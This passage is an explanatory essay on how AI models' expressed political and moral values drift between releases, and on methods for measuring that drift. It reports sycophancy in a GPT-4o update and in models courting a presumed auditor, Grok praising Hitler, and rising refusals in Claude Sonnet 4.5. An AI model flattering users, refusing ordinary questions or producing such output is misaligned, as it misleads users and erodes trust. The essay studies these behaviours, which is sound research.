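# How changing culture, raters and company rules alter the values of successive AI models

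## What does it mean for values to drift from one model to the next?

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict which words come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI turn these models into chatbots and regularly replace them with newer ones. The replacement learns from more recent text, different people judge its answers, and the company has often rewritten its rules since the previous model. Its answers to political and moral questions can therefore differ from its predecessor's, whether or not anyone at the company intended them to. This difference is called value drift.

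Two releases of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are a clear example of drift. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. A scripted user chatted with the model for seven turns and revealed a political identity, then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" After the first reply, the user pressed twice for a direct answer. Another language model, GPT-5.5, scored every answer that took a position, from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

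| User's apparent politics | Grok 3: answers taking a position | Grok 3: mean score | Grok 4.3: answers taking a position | Grok 4.3: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

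For strongly liberal users, the mean answer fell from near-unconditional support for legal abortion to slightly on the restrictive side of the middle. The figures are based on only 34 answers in February and 44 in July, out of 150 each time, because both releases usually declined to take a side. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have missed the change. If every refusal counts as a 5, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda says it is impossible to tell from the data why Grok changed. xAI may have intended the change, or it may have been a by-product of other training decisions.

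### Terms

A model's expressed values are the political and moral positions that its answers convey, whether or not it holds them inwardly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure these values one topic at a time. They ask a model many questions about a topic such as immigration, estimate the probability that each answer is supportive, opposed or neutral, and average these probabilities across the answers. The model's value on immigration is the resulting set of three averages, and drift is the change in each average from one model to another. If the average probability of support rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift on that stance is +0.15. Bhatia and colleagues compare successive points in the training of one model, but the same calculation works for two finished releases.

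Value drift is a change in expressed values from one version of a model to a later one. A version is one fixed release. A generation is a major new version, for which the developer usually runs the first and most expensive stage of training again. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 belong to different generations, whereas GPT-4o remained GPT-4o through five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

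Drift between models is different from a shift within a conversation, though the two are easy to confuse. A model's stance can shift as a chat grows longer because the model bases each reply on everything that came before, as AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes. In Timoneda's transcripts, after a user's first statement about abortion, replies from the Chinese model DeepSeek averaged 6.57 for strongly liberal users and 5.07 for strongly conservative ones. By the fourth statement, the same model's replies averaged 6.91 and 2.92.

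A change that the user asks for also doesn't count as drift. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), researchers told models to endorse or reject particular moral values and recorded their positions on the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic axis and a social axis. The experiment shows how far instructions can steer a model. A comparison of two versions has to use the same instructions and conversation length for both.

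### Where a chat model's values come from

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text that the developer has gathered from websites, books, news and forums. Its values at this stage come from the people who wrote the text and the staff who chose which of it to keep. These influences change as people write new things and as developers switch sources. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, found that the BERT family of models was more socially conservative than the GPT series. They suggested that the shift from books to web pages as the main training material might be part of the reason, since modern web text tends to be more liberal. When they trained one model, RoBERTa, further on left-leaning Reddit forums, it moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10.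 Most of their other attempts produced much smaller shifts.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce another question about Germany. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant, starting by training it to imitate example answers. According to OpenAI, people write some of these examples and existing models write others. An older model can therefore pass values on to a newer one.

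The choice of training examples strongly affects the values a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama 3 model on two popular public datasets, Alpaca and WildChat. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral one. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies, and Bhatia and colleagues think it likely that the Llama model picked up this tendency from the data.

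The developer next pays people, called raters, to write, compare or score answers. In the standard procedure, as Timoneda describes it, the model generates four to nine answers to a prompt and raters rank them from best to worst. The developer trains a separate reward model on these rankings, called preference data, to predict which answers raters would favour. It then adjusts the chat model so that answers the reward model scores highly become more likely. Values enter through the raters' own judgement and through the rater guidelines, the developer's instructions on what counts as a good or harmful answer. A developer can hire raters in a different country or revise the guidelines between releases. It can also have another language model do the rating, which is called AI feedback.

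It is less certain how much ratings add to the effect of example answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on standard public preference data seldom changed the values a model had learned from example answers, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar stances. The model's stances did change when they used a dataset built so that the preferred and rejected answers expressed different values. Companies keep their preference data private, so outsiders do not know which case is typical.

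Post-training as a whole can substantially change a model's political answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares Falcon 3 before and after post-training, using 46 items from an American election survey. The share of conservative answers fell from 37% to 20%. Both versions share the same pretraining text, so the date of that text cannot explain the difference.

The specification, a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, sits above the raters. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a "formal framework for model behavior". A specification reflects the values of the staff who write it and the people they choose to consult. It shapes the model indirectly. OpenAI's reward signals, for example, take into account agreement with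 the Model Spec as well as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers revise these documents, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a revision that "explicitly embraces intellectual freedom".

The system prompt comes last. It contains the standing instructions that a finished model receives before the user's message. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without any training, so a public service can change while the model version stays the same. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that companies disclose such edits inconsistently. Researchers also cannot go back and ask what a chatbot would have answered last month. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a recent example. The government launched its America.gov chatbot on September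 29, 2026, and the chatbot's first answers contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election and other subjects. Within two days, it had stopped addressing certain political questions. People speculated that the administration had interfered, but outsiders cannot tell a new instruction from a new filter.

### An accounting identity

Those sources of change fit into a single line of bookkeeping:

*measured difference between two versions = effect of new text + effect of new raters and guidelines + effect of new developer rules + inheritance from earlier models + effect of changes in size and method + measurement error + interactions*

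Each effect is the difference that would appear if the developer changed only that ingredient. The equation holds by definition, because the interactions term is whatever difference the separate effects don't account for. It therefore can't be used to predict which term is large.

A model's values can also depend on its size and training method. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in every model family it covered, larger models were more left-leaning and libertarian than smaller ones. When Bhatia and colleagues trained on the same preference dataset with different algorithms, support for climate action rose by 0.01 with one and 0.27 with another.

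Measurement error is larger than one might expect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested several chatbots on the same items over 25 days. On presidential actions, four of the systems gave answers that differed from their own earlier ones by 0.46 to 0.62 points, and most of that difference appeared within one day. The same systems differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so the variation within a system was more than half the size of the difference between systems. Rewording the questions can also change the results. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to paraphrased Political Compass statements correlated closely with answers to the originals (0.92 in English), but some models' final coordinates changed substantially.

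A GPT-4o update is an example of how changes to a model can interact. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, combining several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear.

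Hunting for drift by putting the same questions to two public releases measures only the total change in their answers. A half-point shift to the left could come entirely from newer training text, or newer text could have moved the answers two points left while new company rules moved them one and a half points back. Even if the answers don't change at all, large effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

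Isolating one influence on a model's values requires holding the others constant. New York Times reporters came close to doing this with Grok, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They gave Grok the system prompts xAI had used on different dates and asked it 41 political questions under each one. With the prompt from July 11, 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, although Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Since the reporters varied little besides the prompt, most of that shift came from the developer's rules.

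### Unintended drift, deliberate change and correction

The equation sorts changes by cause, not by intention. People who complain about drift usually have intention in mind, but they tend not to distinguish between changes nobody wanted, changes a developer chose, and repairs of an earlier fault.

The GPT-4o update was unintended drift. OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. Within days it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. This was a correction in a fairly strict sense, because the Model Spec OpenAI had published before the update already discouraged sycophancy.

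Grok's changes in mid-2025 were at least partly deliberate. According to WBUR (2025), Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates". An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) attributed a wider rightward tilt that July to a new system prompt. It is hard to name a standard, other than Musk's own view, by which the first answer needed fixing. Musk also objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support, according to The Decoder. A deliberate change can also cause unintended drift. After xAI instructed Grok to be "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler, and the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

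Other changes are harder to classify. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how a leading "right?" at the end of a question affects a model's agreement, compared with a neutral wording. For OpenAI's models, the effect went from +4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and four of the five other families also moved from zero or above to below zero. Developers appear to have corrected sycophancy, but they may have overshot in the newest models, since a tag that carries no information should make no difference in either direction. It is just as hard to tell whether developers intended the political shifts that *Changing Tunes* recorded over 36 weeks, which were small but often coincided with new releases.

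### Cultural fashion

Much of the worry about drift concerns cultural fashion, meaning a shift in prevailing opinion or vocabulary caused more by imitation or pressure than by new reasons or evidence. This definition covers only how a view spread, so a fashionable view may or may not be right.

On the American left, "Latinx" is a plausible example. The word spread quickly through universities, newsrooms and Democratic campaigns in the later 2010s, though few Hispanic Americans used it for themselves, and by the early 2020s some Democratic politicians and Hispanic organisations had dropped it. On the right, "critical race theory" followed a similar course. The term named a school of legal scholarship until 2020 and 2021, when conservative activists, broadcasters and legislators began applying it to a wide range of lessons and staff training about race. A few years later, many of them had moved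 on to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Defenders of "Latinx" can argue that it includes people who are neither men nor women, and defenders of the broader use of "critical race theory" can argue that it picks out teaching that parents had grounds to oppose. Most real shifts involve both reasons and imitation, which is why people disagree about whether anyone can tell fashion from moral progress.

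A fashion can enter a model at every stage of development. Writers quickly produce a lot of text in the new vocabulary, and raters bring the same habits to their work. Fashion can also affect company rules. Metaxa and Engler argue that developers choose how to handle political answers partly in response to "prevailing political headwinds". The model may also keep a fashion after its first followers have dropped it, since the old text usually stays in the training data.

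## How can a change in expressed values be measured?

Researchers measure drift by putting the same questions to an older and a newer version of a model, scoring the answers and comparing the scores. The questions can come from a questionnaire or from a parliament's voting record. The model can pick an option or write freely, and a formula, another model or a panel of people can score its answers. Many of these choices can shift a score as much as a real change in the model would.

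### Questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is popular with researchers because it is quick and gives a simple result. The model chooses one of four answers to each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and receives an economic and a social score. A large enough change in either score suggests a broad political shift.

The test's makers do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the scores. Eighteen statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing the answer to one of these statements from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, or the social score by 0.47. The economic score is noisier because fewer statements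 determine it. By their figures, random answers would typically land about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

Random answers average out to the centre of the political compass, so a model that can't follow the questions looks moderate. The smallest model Debevc and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, and 50% of its individual answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as expected from guessing. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the figure was 71% on economic statements. A newer, more capable version can therefore appear to have moved left when it has only become better at answering consistently. This may partly explain why larger models tend to score further left.

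A model's score can also move towards the centre because it answers less strongly, even if it keeps taking the same sides. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma 3 model to answer as a centrist, the share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. If a developer trained its next model to sound more measured, the test could show a political shift that was mostly a change of tone.

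The test has problems even for human respondents. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test's makers have documented little about how they developed or tried out the statements. Some statements are loaded, and others have little to do with politics, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things." The makers also don't seem to have substantially revised the test since 2001. Old and new models can therefore be compared on the same statements, but the test can't detect drift on an issue that has become contentious since then.

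### How much the wording matters

A single run of the test uses one wording, one language and one answer format. Debevc and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by running the test in 300 configurations on each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the answers and other features. They recorded the probability the model gave to each of the four answers, so that random sampling wouldn't affect the result.

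The larger models mostly scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, but their exact positions depended on the set-up. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The order of the options can matter far more. If the first option is "strongly disagree", a model that always picks it, regardless of the statement, would score 0.0 on the economic axis and a markedly authoritarian +4.36 on the social axis. Researchers can remove this error by reversing the order in half of the runs and averaging the scores.

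Some instructions change the answers themselves. One version of the prompt told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a chat format, this moved the models' social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction. On a four-step scale, agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on average. Agreement with a claim about astrology rose by almost as much (1.20 steps), so the shift doesn't show that the models have hidden political views. The instruction seems to have made them agree more with whatever statement they were given.

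Averaging over many set-ups gives a steadier estimate, but the estimate still depends on which set-ups the researcher chose. To detect drift, it is more useful to check whether the newer version differs from the older one in the same direction under most set-ups. A change that appears with one wording but not with another is weak evidence of a change in values.

### Parliamentary votes

Researchers can also ask a model to vote on motions that a parliament has already decided. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and asked each model to answer "for" or "against", with "abstain" also allowed for the Spanish motions. The simplest measure is the share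 of motions on which a model votes the same way as each party.

Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on the same map. Political scientists have rated most of the parties on economic and cultural axes in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. The researchers used a regression to learn which voting patterns go with which ratings, then applied the same formula to the models' votes. To check the formula, they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from its votes. Depending on the country and axis, votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert ratings.

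This method can detect a shift relative to real parties on concrete policies, and thousands of motions make it far more precise than 62 statements do. Researchers can also include every motion from a given period instead of hand-picking the questions. However, the map is based on only 9 to 15 parties per country, and the models still have to give one-word answers. A newer version's training text may also include reports of how the parties voted on motions that an older version had never encountered, which makes the two versions' results less comparable.

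### Open-ended answers

People rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word reply, so researchers can get closer to ordinary use by letting the model write freely and then classifying the stance of its response. Faulborn and colleagues did this with 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. They used each statement in its original form, as a paraphrase and in a version expressing the opposite political view. They paired each form with ten lead-ins, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", which made 30 prompts per statement. Running each prompt three times on each of 11 models produced 88,110 responses.

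A separate model labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. The bias score comes from the following calculation:

*bias towards a side = share of that side's statements the model agrees with − share it disagrees with*

*overall bias = (bias towards the right − bias towards the left) / 2*

The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, its bias towards the left is 0.4. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its bias towards the right is −0.2, and its overall bias is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores 0 because it favours neither side. This is an advantage over a questionnaire that would count some of that agreement as ideology.

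Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with the World Values Survey items. This matters for any long comparison that starts with the models they tested, which are now old. If the test overstated GPT-3.5's lean but doesn't overstate its successor's, the successor will seem to have moved towards the centre. They also found that scores often varied from prompt to prompt, so letting models write freely does not solve the problem of wording.

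Models can have answering habits that distort yes/no tests of their moral views. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured these habits in ten models over 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. A consistent respondent who answers "yes" to one question should answer "no" to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, usually answered "no" to both. It scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both questions every time. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70, and a bias towards the option printed last accounted for −0.21. If a successor lacked these habits, a yes/no test would show a large change in moral views even if the two models would have made the same decisions.

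Checking both forms of the question is not always enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on the same measure, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards whichever answer meant "yes". That bias fell to about +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

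Free-text answers avoided most of this trouble. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, two judging models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer. The results also closely matched the models' ratings of the same actions on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). However, a choice between two courses of action is easier to label than the stance of an essay on immigration. On their harder task, Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the responses because their classifier was not confident enough about them.

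### Human ratings of slant

All of these methods depend on the researcher's idea of what counts as left or right. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University had the public judge instead. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and that more than 10,000 people in the United States then rated the slant of the answers.

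On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which respondents rated close to neutral on average. xAI's models came second, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased output. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the answers less slanted and trusted them more.

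People can notice what an answer leaves out, which a count of positions would miss. An answer from an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents rated it as left-leaning. Successive versions of a model can reach the same conclusion but leave out different considerations.

The method's weakness is that it measures perceived slant, which is not the same as error. Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer may seem biased to someone who disputes the facts. Using ratings to track drift is also risky because the public's sense of the political centre moves too. If one panel rated a model in 2025 and another rated its successor in 2027, a difference in ratings could come from the models or from the raters. Researchers could address this by keeping the old answers and having the same people rate both sets without knowing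 which is which. Harrison reports that surveys of this size are still too expensive to run regularly.

### The model's guess about who is asking

A model's answers can also depend on who it infers is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center political typology quiz and 1,540 items from Pew's surveys. They varied only the prompt's description of the person asking and collected 30,990 responses.

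When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models tended to identify the person as an auditor, researcher or academic. When asked which answer that person would expect, the models chose the one associated with Democrats 75% of the time, nearly as often as when the prompt described the asker as a progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure sycophancy towards the presumed auditor.

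The measured lean may still be real, since an ordinary user who says nothing about themselves may get similar answers. But the model's guess about who is asking adds another possible explanation for a change between versions. A new release might score further to the right because its positions have changed, because it is less sycophantic, or because it no longer assumes that a bare questionnaire comes from a left-leaning academic. One way to separate these explanations is to test both versions with the same range of explicitly described users, as Timoneda did with the scripted conversations about abortion. If the answers move for every kind of user, a changed guess about the auditor probably doesn't explain the shift.

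### Changes under an unchanged name

The comparisons so far assume that a model version stays the same while researchers test it, which is often hard to verify when a company runs the model on its own servers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* tracked five chatbot set-ups from September 13 to October 12, 2026. Twice a day, in fresh chats, each set-up scored 40 actions by American presidents from −5 (very harmful to the country in the long run) to +5 (very beneficial).

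The study defines drift over *d* days, for one model and one presidential action, as

*drift(d) = 1/(4N) × Σ |v(t + d, i) − v(t, j)|*

Here *v(t, j)* is the score in run *j* on day *t*, and *N* is the number of pairs of days that are *d* days apart. For each pair, the sum includes all four ways of matching a run on one day with a run on the other. If a chatbot scored an action +3 and +2 on Monday and +1 and +2 on Thursday, the four differences would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the drift for that pair of days would be their average, 1.

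The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation always adds to the total, and even an unchanged model will show some drift. The study compares measured drift with the difference between two runs on the same day, which was 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini and 0.55 for Mistral's chatbot. Drift over one day was 0.08 to 0.20 points higher than this baseline. The study attributes most of the increase to the order of the items, which stayed the same within a day but changed overnight.

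Mistral's daily scores changed in a single jump on September 27, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The jump looks like a gradual change when drift is measured by the gap between days, rising from 0.67 points over one day to about 1.0 over 25 days, because days further apart were more likely to fall on either side of it. Afterwards, the average size of the chatbot's scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments became almost three times as long. The most visible sign in the interface was a renamed menu option. The chatbot's judgements also moved closer to those of the other systems, so a researcher could easily have described the jump as a move towards the mainstream.

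Two Claude models changed temporarily. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January, wrote longer comments and gave hypothetical reforms lower scores. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, then returned to normal. Anthropic had published no change to the system prompt, and the author could not establish the cause. A researcher who tested Opus 5 on one of those days and Opus 5.5 a week later might have mistaken a temporary fault or experiment for a difference between generations.

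Researchers usually prefer to send questions directly to a named model through a developer interface to avoid changes in the chat service itself, but this doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Huang sent repeated questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that a measure of its preference for the first option fell by 0.091 over seven weeks, although the model's identifier had not changed. When Huang repeated identical prompts to two other Claude models two and four weeks apart, their average moral stance moved by less than 0.01. The Sonnet 4.6 result concerns a habit of answering, so it doesn't show that the model's values changed, but it is a reason researchers should record the date of every test as well as the name of the model.

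### Comparing a version with itself

A null test shows how much drift an instrument registers when there is none. The researcher runs the full test twice on the same version and compares the results as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied this method to safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model declines power or resources that it doesn't need. The method works equally well for political questions.

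Kaplan ran the null test on 40 set-ups of two small models. On the questions about power and resources, two samples from the same set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected, since such an interval should miss the true value about one time in 20. Ten such cases would have meant that the error estimates were too small and that any drift Kaplan later reported was doubtful.

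The null test has to match the main comparison. Two runs made a minute apart with identical prompts will not reveal variation caused by reordered questions or a different server. Repeating the test a few weeks later would capture more of this variation, but it might also capture an unannounced update to the model.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose that two versions each answer 200 independent yes/no questions. The older version agrees with 55% of the statements and the newer one with 50%. The standard error, which describes how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

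*√(0.55 × 0.45/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points*

The gap is only as large as its standard error, so the test has not shown a change. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions, or about 800 per version.

Even 800 questions per version is a bare minimum. If the true gap were exactly 5 points, the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. Kaplan uses a stricter standard of 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Meeting that standard here would take about 1,560 questions per version.

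Putting the same questions to both versions can greatly reduce this number. Almost any model will agree with some statements, and if the versions get separate sets of questions, one may happen to get more of these. A shared set removes this source of chance. Suppose both versions answer the same 200 questions and give the same answer to 170 of them. Only the older version agrees on 20 of the others, and only the newer one agrees on the remaining 10. The totals are still 55% and 50%, but the standard error falls to 2.7 points, and about 240 questions would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors.

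| Design | Standard error of the difference | Size of a 5-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 62 different questions per version | 9.0 points | 0.6 |
| 200 different questions per version | 5.0 points | 1.0 |
| 800 different questions per version | 2.5 points | 2.0 |
| 1,560 different questions per version | 1.8 points | 2.8 |
| The same 200 questions, with 30 answers that differ | 2.7 points | 1.8 |

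Reusing the questions helps less if a model's answers change at random from one run to the next, because many of the differences between versions will then be noise. Asking each question several times reduces that noise. But a model that agrees with one paraphrase of a question will probably agree with the others, so six paraphrases don't count as six independent questions. Kaplan therefore treats each group of paraphrases as a single unit when calculating the error.

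A result of "no significant change" should also be reported with a confidence interval. In the example with 200 different questions per version, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in agreement runs from about −5 to +15 points, so the data are compatible with no drift but also with a substantial fall.

Testing a model in only one setting can miss a change in its values, however many questions are asked. Kaplan trained one copy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical answers and another on a set in which 75% of the answers were harmful. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, the second copy declined unneeded power and resources 1.2 points less often than the first, a difference within the noise. With reasoning turned off, the gap was 30.4 points.

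## Have successive models moved politically?

Most tests still place the leading chatbots left of centre, as they did in 2023. Several studies have found that newer versions of ChatGPT lean less to the left than older ones. Others have found no change or a move further left, sometimes using the same models and the same questionnaire. Most of the evidence concerns one company, OpenAI.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

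*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering almost everything, but 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains little of the change. These figures don't show whether the answers moved left or right. GPT-4's refusals also make the direction hard to measure, since a political score for June would cover only the about 330 questions it still answered.

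In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave the Political Compass Test 100 times each to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had dated 13 days apart in March 2023. GPT-4 scored closer to the centre on both axes, averaging −5.40 on the economic axis and −4.73 on the social axis, compared with −6.59 and −6.07 for GPT-3.5. The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers called them negligible in practice. Across all runs, including some in which the models played political roles, GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3% of the time.

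Milder answers could account for the whole difference. A fall of 28 percentage points corresponds to about 5 of the 18 economic statements and 12 of the 43 social ones. If the steps between answers are equal, softening one answer by one step moves the economic score by about 0.37 points or the social score by about 0.16, based on the weights that Debevc and colleagues estimated. If all the softened answers had been on the libertarian left, GPT-4 would have scored about 1.9 points closer to the centre on each axis without changing sides on any statement. The actual gaps were smaller, at 1.2 and 1.3 points.

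Liu, Panwang and Gu's *"Turning right"?* (2025) drew much more press attention. Liu, Panwang and Gu used the same test and collected 3,000 responses from each of several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025). They spread the prompts over three accounts, kept the default randomness and prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones. Every version scored on the libertarian left, but newer versions scored further right. GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*.

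The researchers repeated the test so many times that random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. But they used the same 62 statements each time, so we can't tell from the extra runs whether the shift would appear with different questions.

### Later versions of GPT

In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used dated version identifiers so that OpenAI couldn't swap the model partway through, and they varied the prompts. Across 4,000 answers, newer models appeared less left-leaning, though their answers to personality tests still resembled those of progressives. This is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier result, because all four people who wrote the 2024 comparison also worked on this one.

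A month later, *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 was further left than GPT-3.5. The researchers gave three generations of OpenAI models the Political Compass Test in English and Spanish. The table shows the models' scores next to those from Weber and colleagues, economic score first and social score second.

| Model | Weber and colleagues | Levy Yeyati and colleagues, English | Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Spanish |
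|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −6.59, −6.07 | −2.77, −4.15 | −1.72, −4.24 |
| GPT-4 | −5.40, −4.73 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | −1.86, −4.57 | −2.15, −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | −3.65, −5.20 | −3.34, −5.77 |

On the economic axis, OpenAI's models appear to have moved right and then left by a larger amount when tested in English, but steadily left when tested in Spanish. Switching GPT-3.5 from English to Spanish changed its economic score by 1.05 points, or 88% of the average gap between the three models in English. Switching it from English to French changed the score by 2.24 points.

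The two studies of GPT-3.5 also differ by nearly 4 points on its economic score. One likely reason is that Levy Yeyati and colleagues averaged over six instructions, one neutral and five telling the model to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political tradition, ranging from Peronism to libertarianism. Models differ in how well they follow such instructions. When Weber and colleagues assigned each model four political roles, GPT-3.5 landed in the intended quarter of the compass for only one of them, while GPT-4 did so for all four. An average over roles therefore depends partly on how well a model plays them, so it is weak evidence that the default politics of OpenAI's models moved left. It is still a reason to doubt that they steadily moved right.

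Few researchers have compared successive models from several companies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* repeated a 2024 test with the same prompts to see whether chatbots had moved right in response to politics in Washington. Among the mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok), only Grok had clearly moved right. That result depended on the test, since Grok moved right on the Political Compass but was classed as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's political typology quiz.

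Refusals complicated the results for two of the five chatbots. Gemini declined to answer despite repeated prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and sometimes said it was picking an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. A questionnaire score for Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have little to do with how it discusses politics in ordinary use.

### Tracking models week by week

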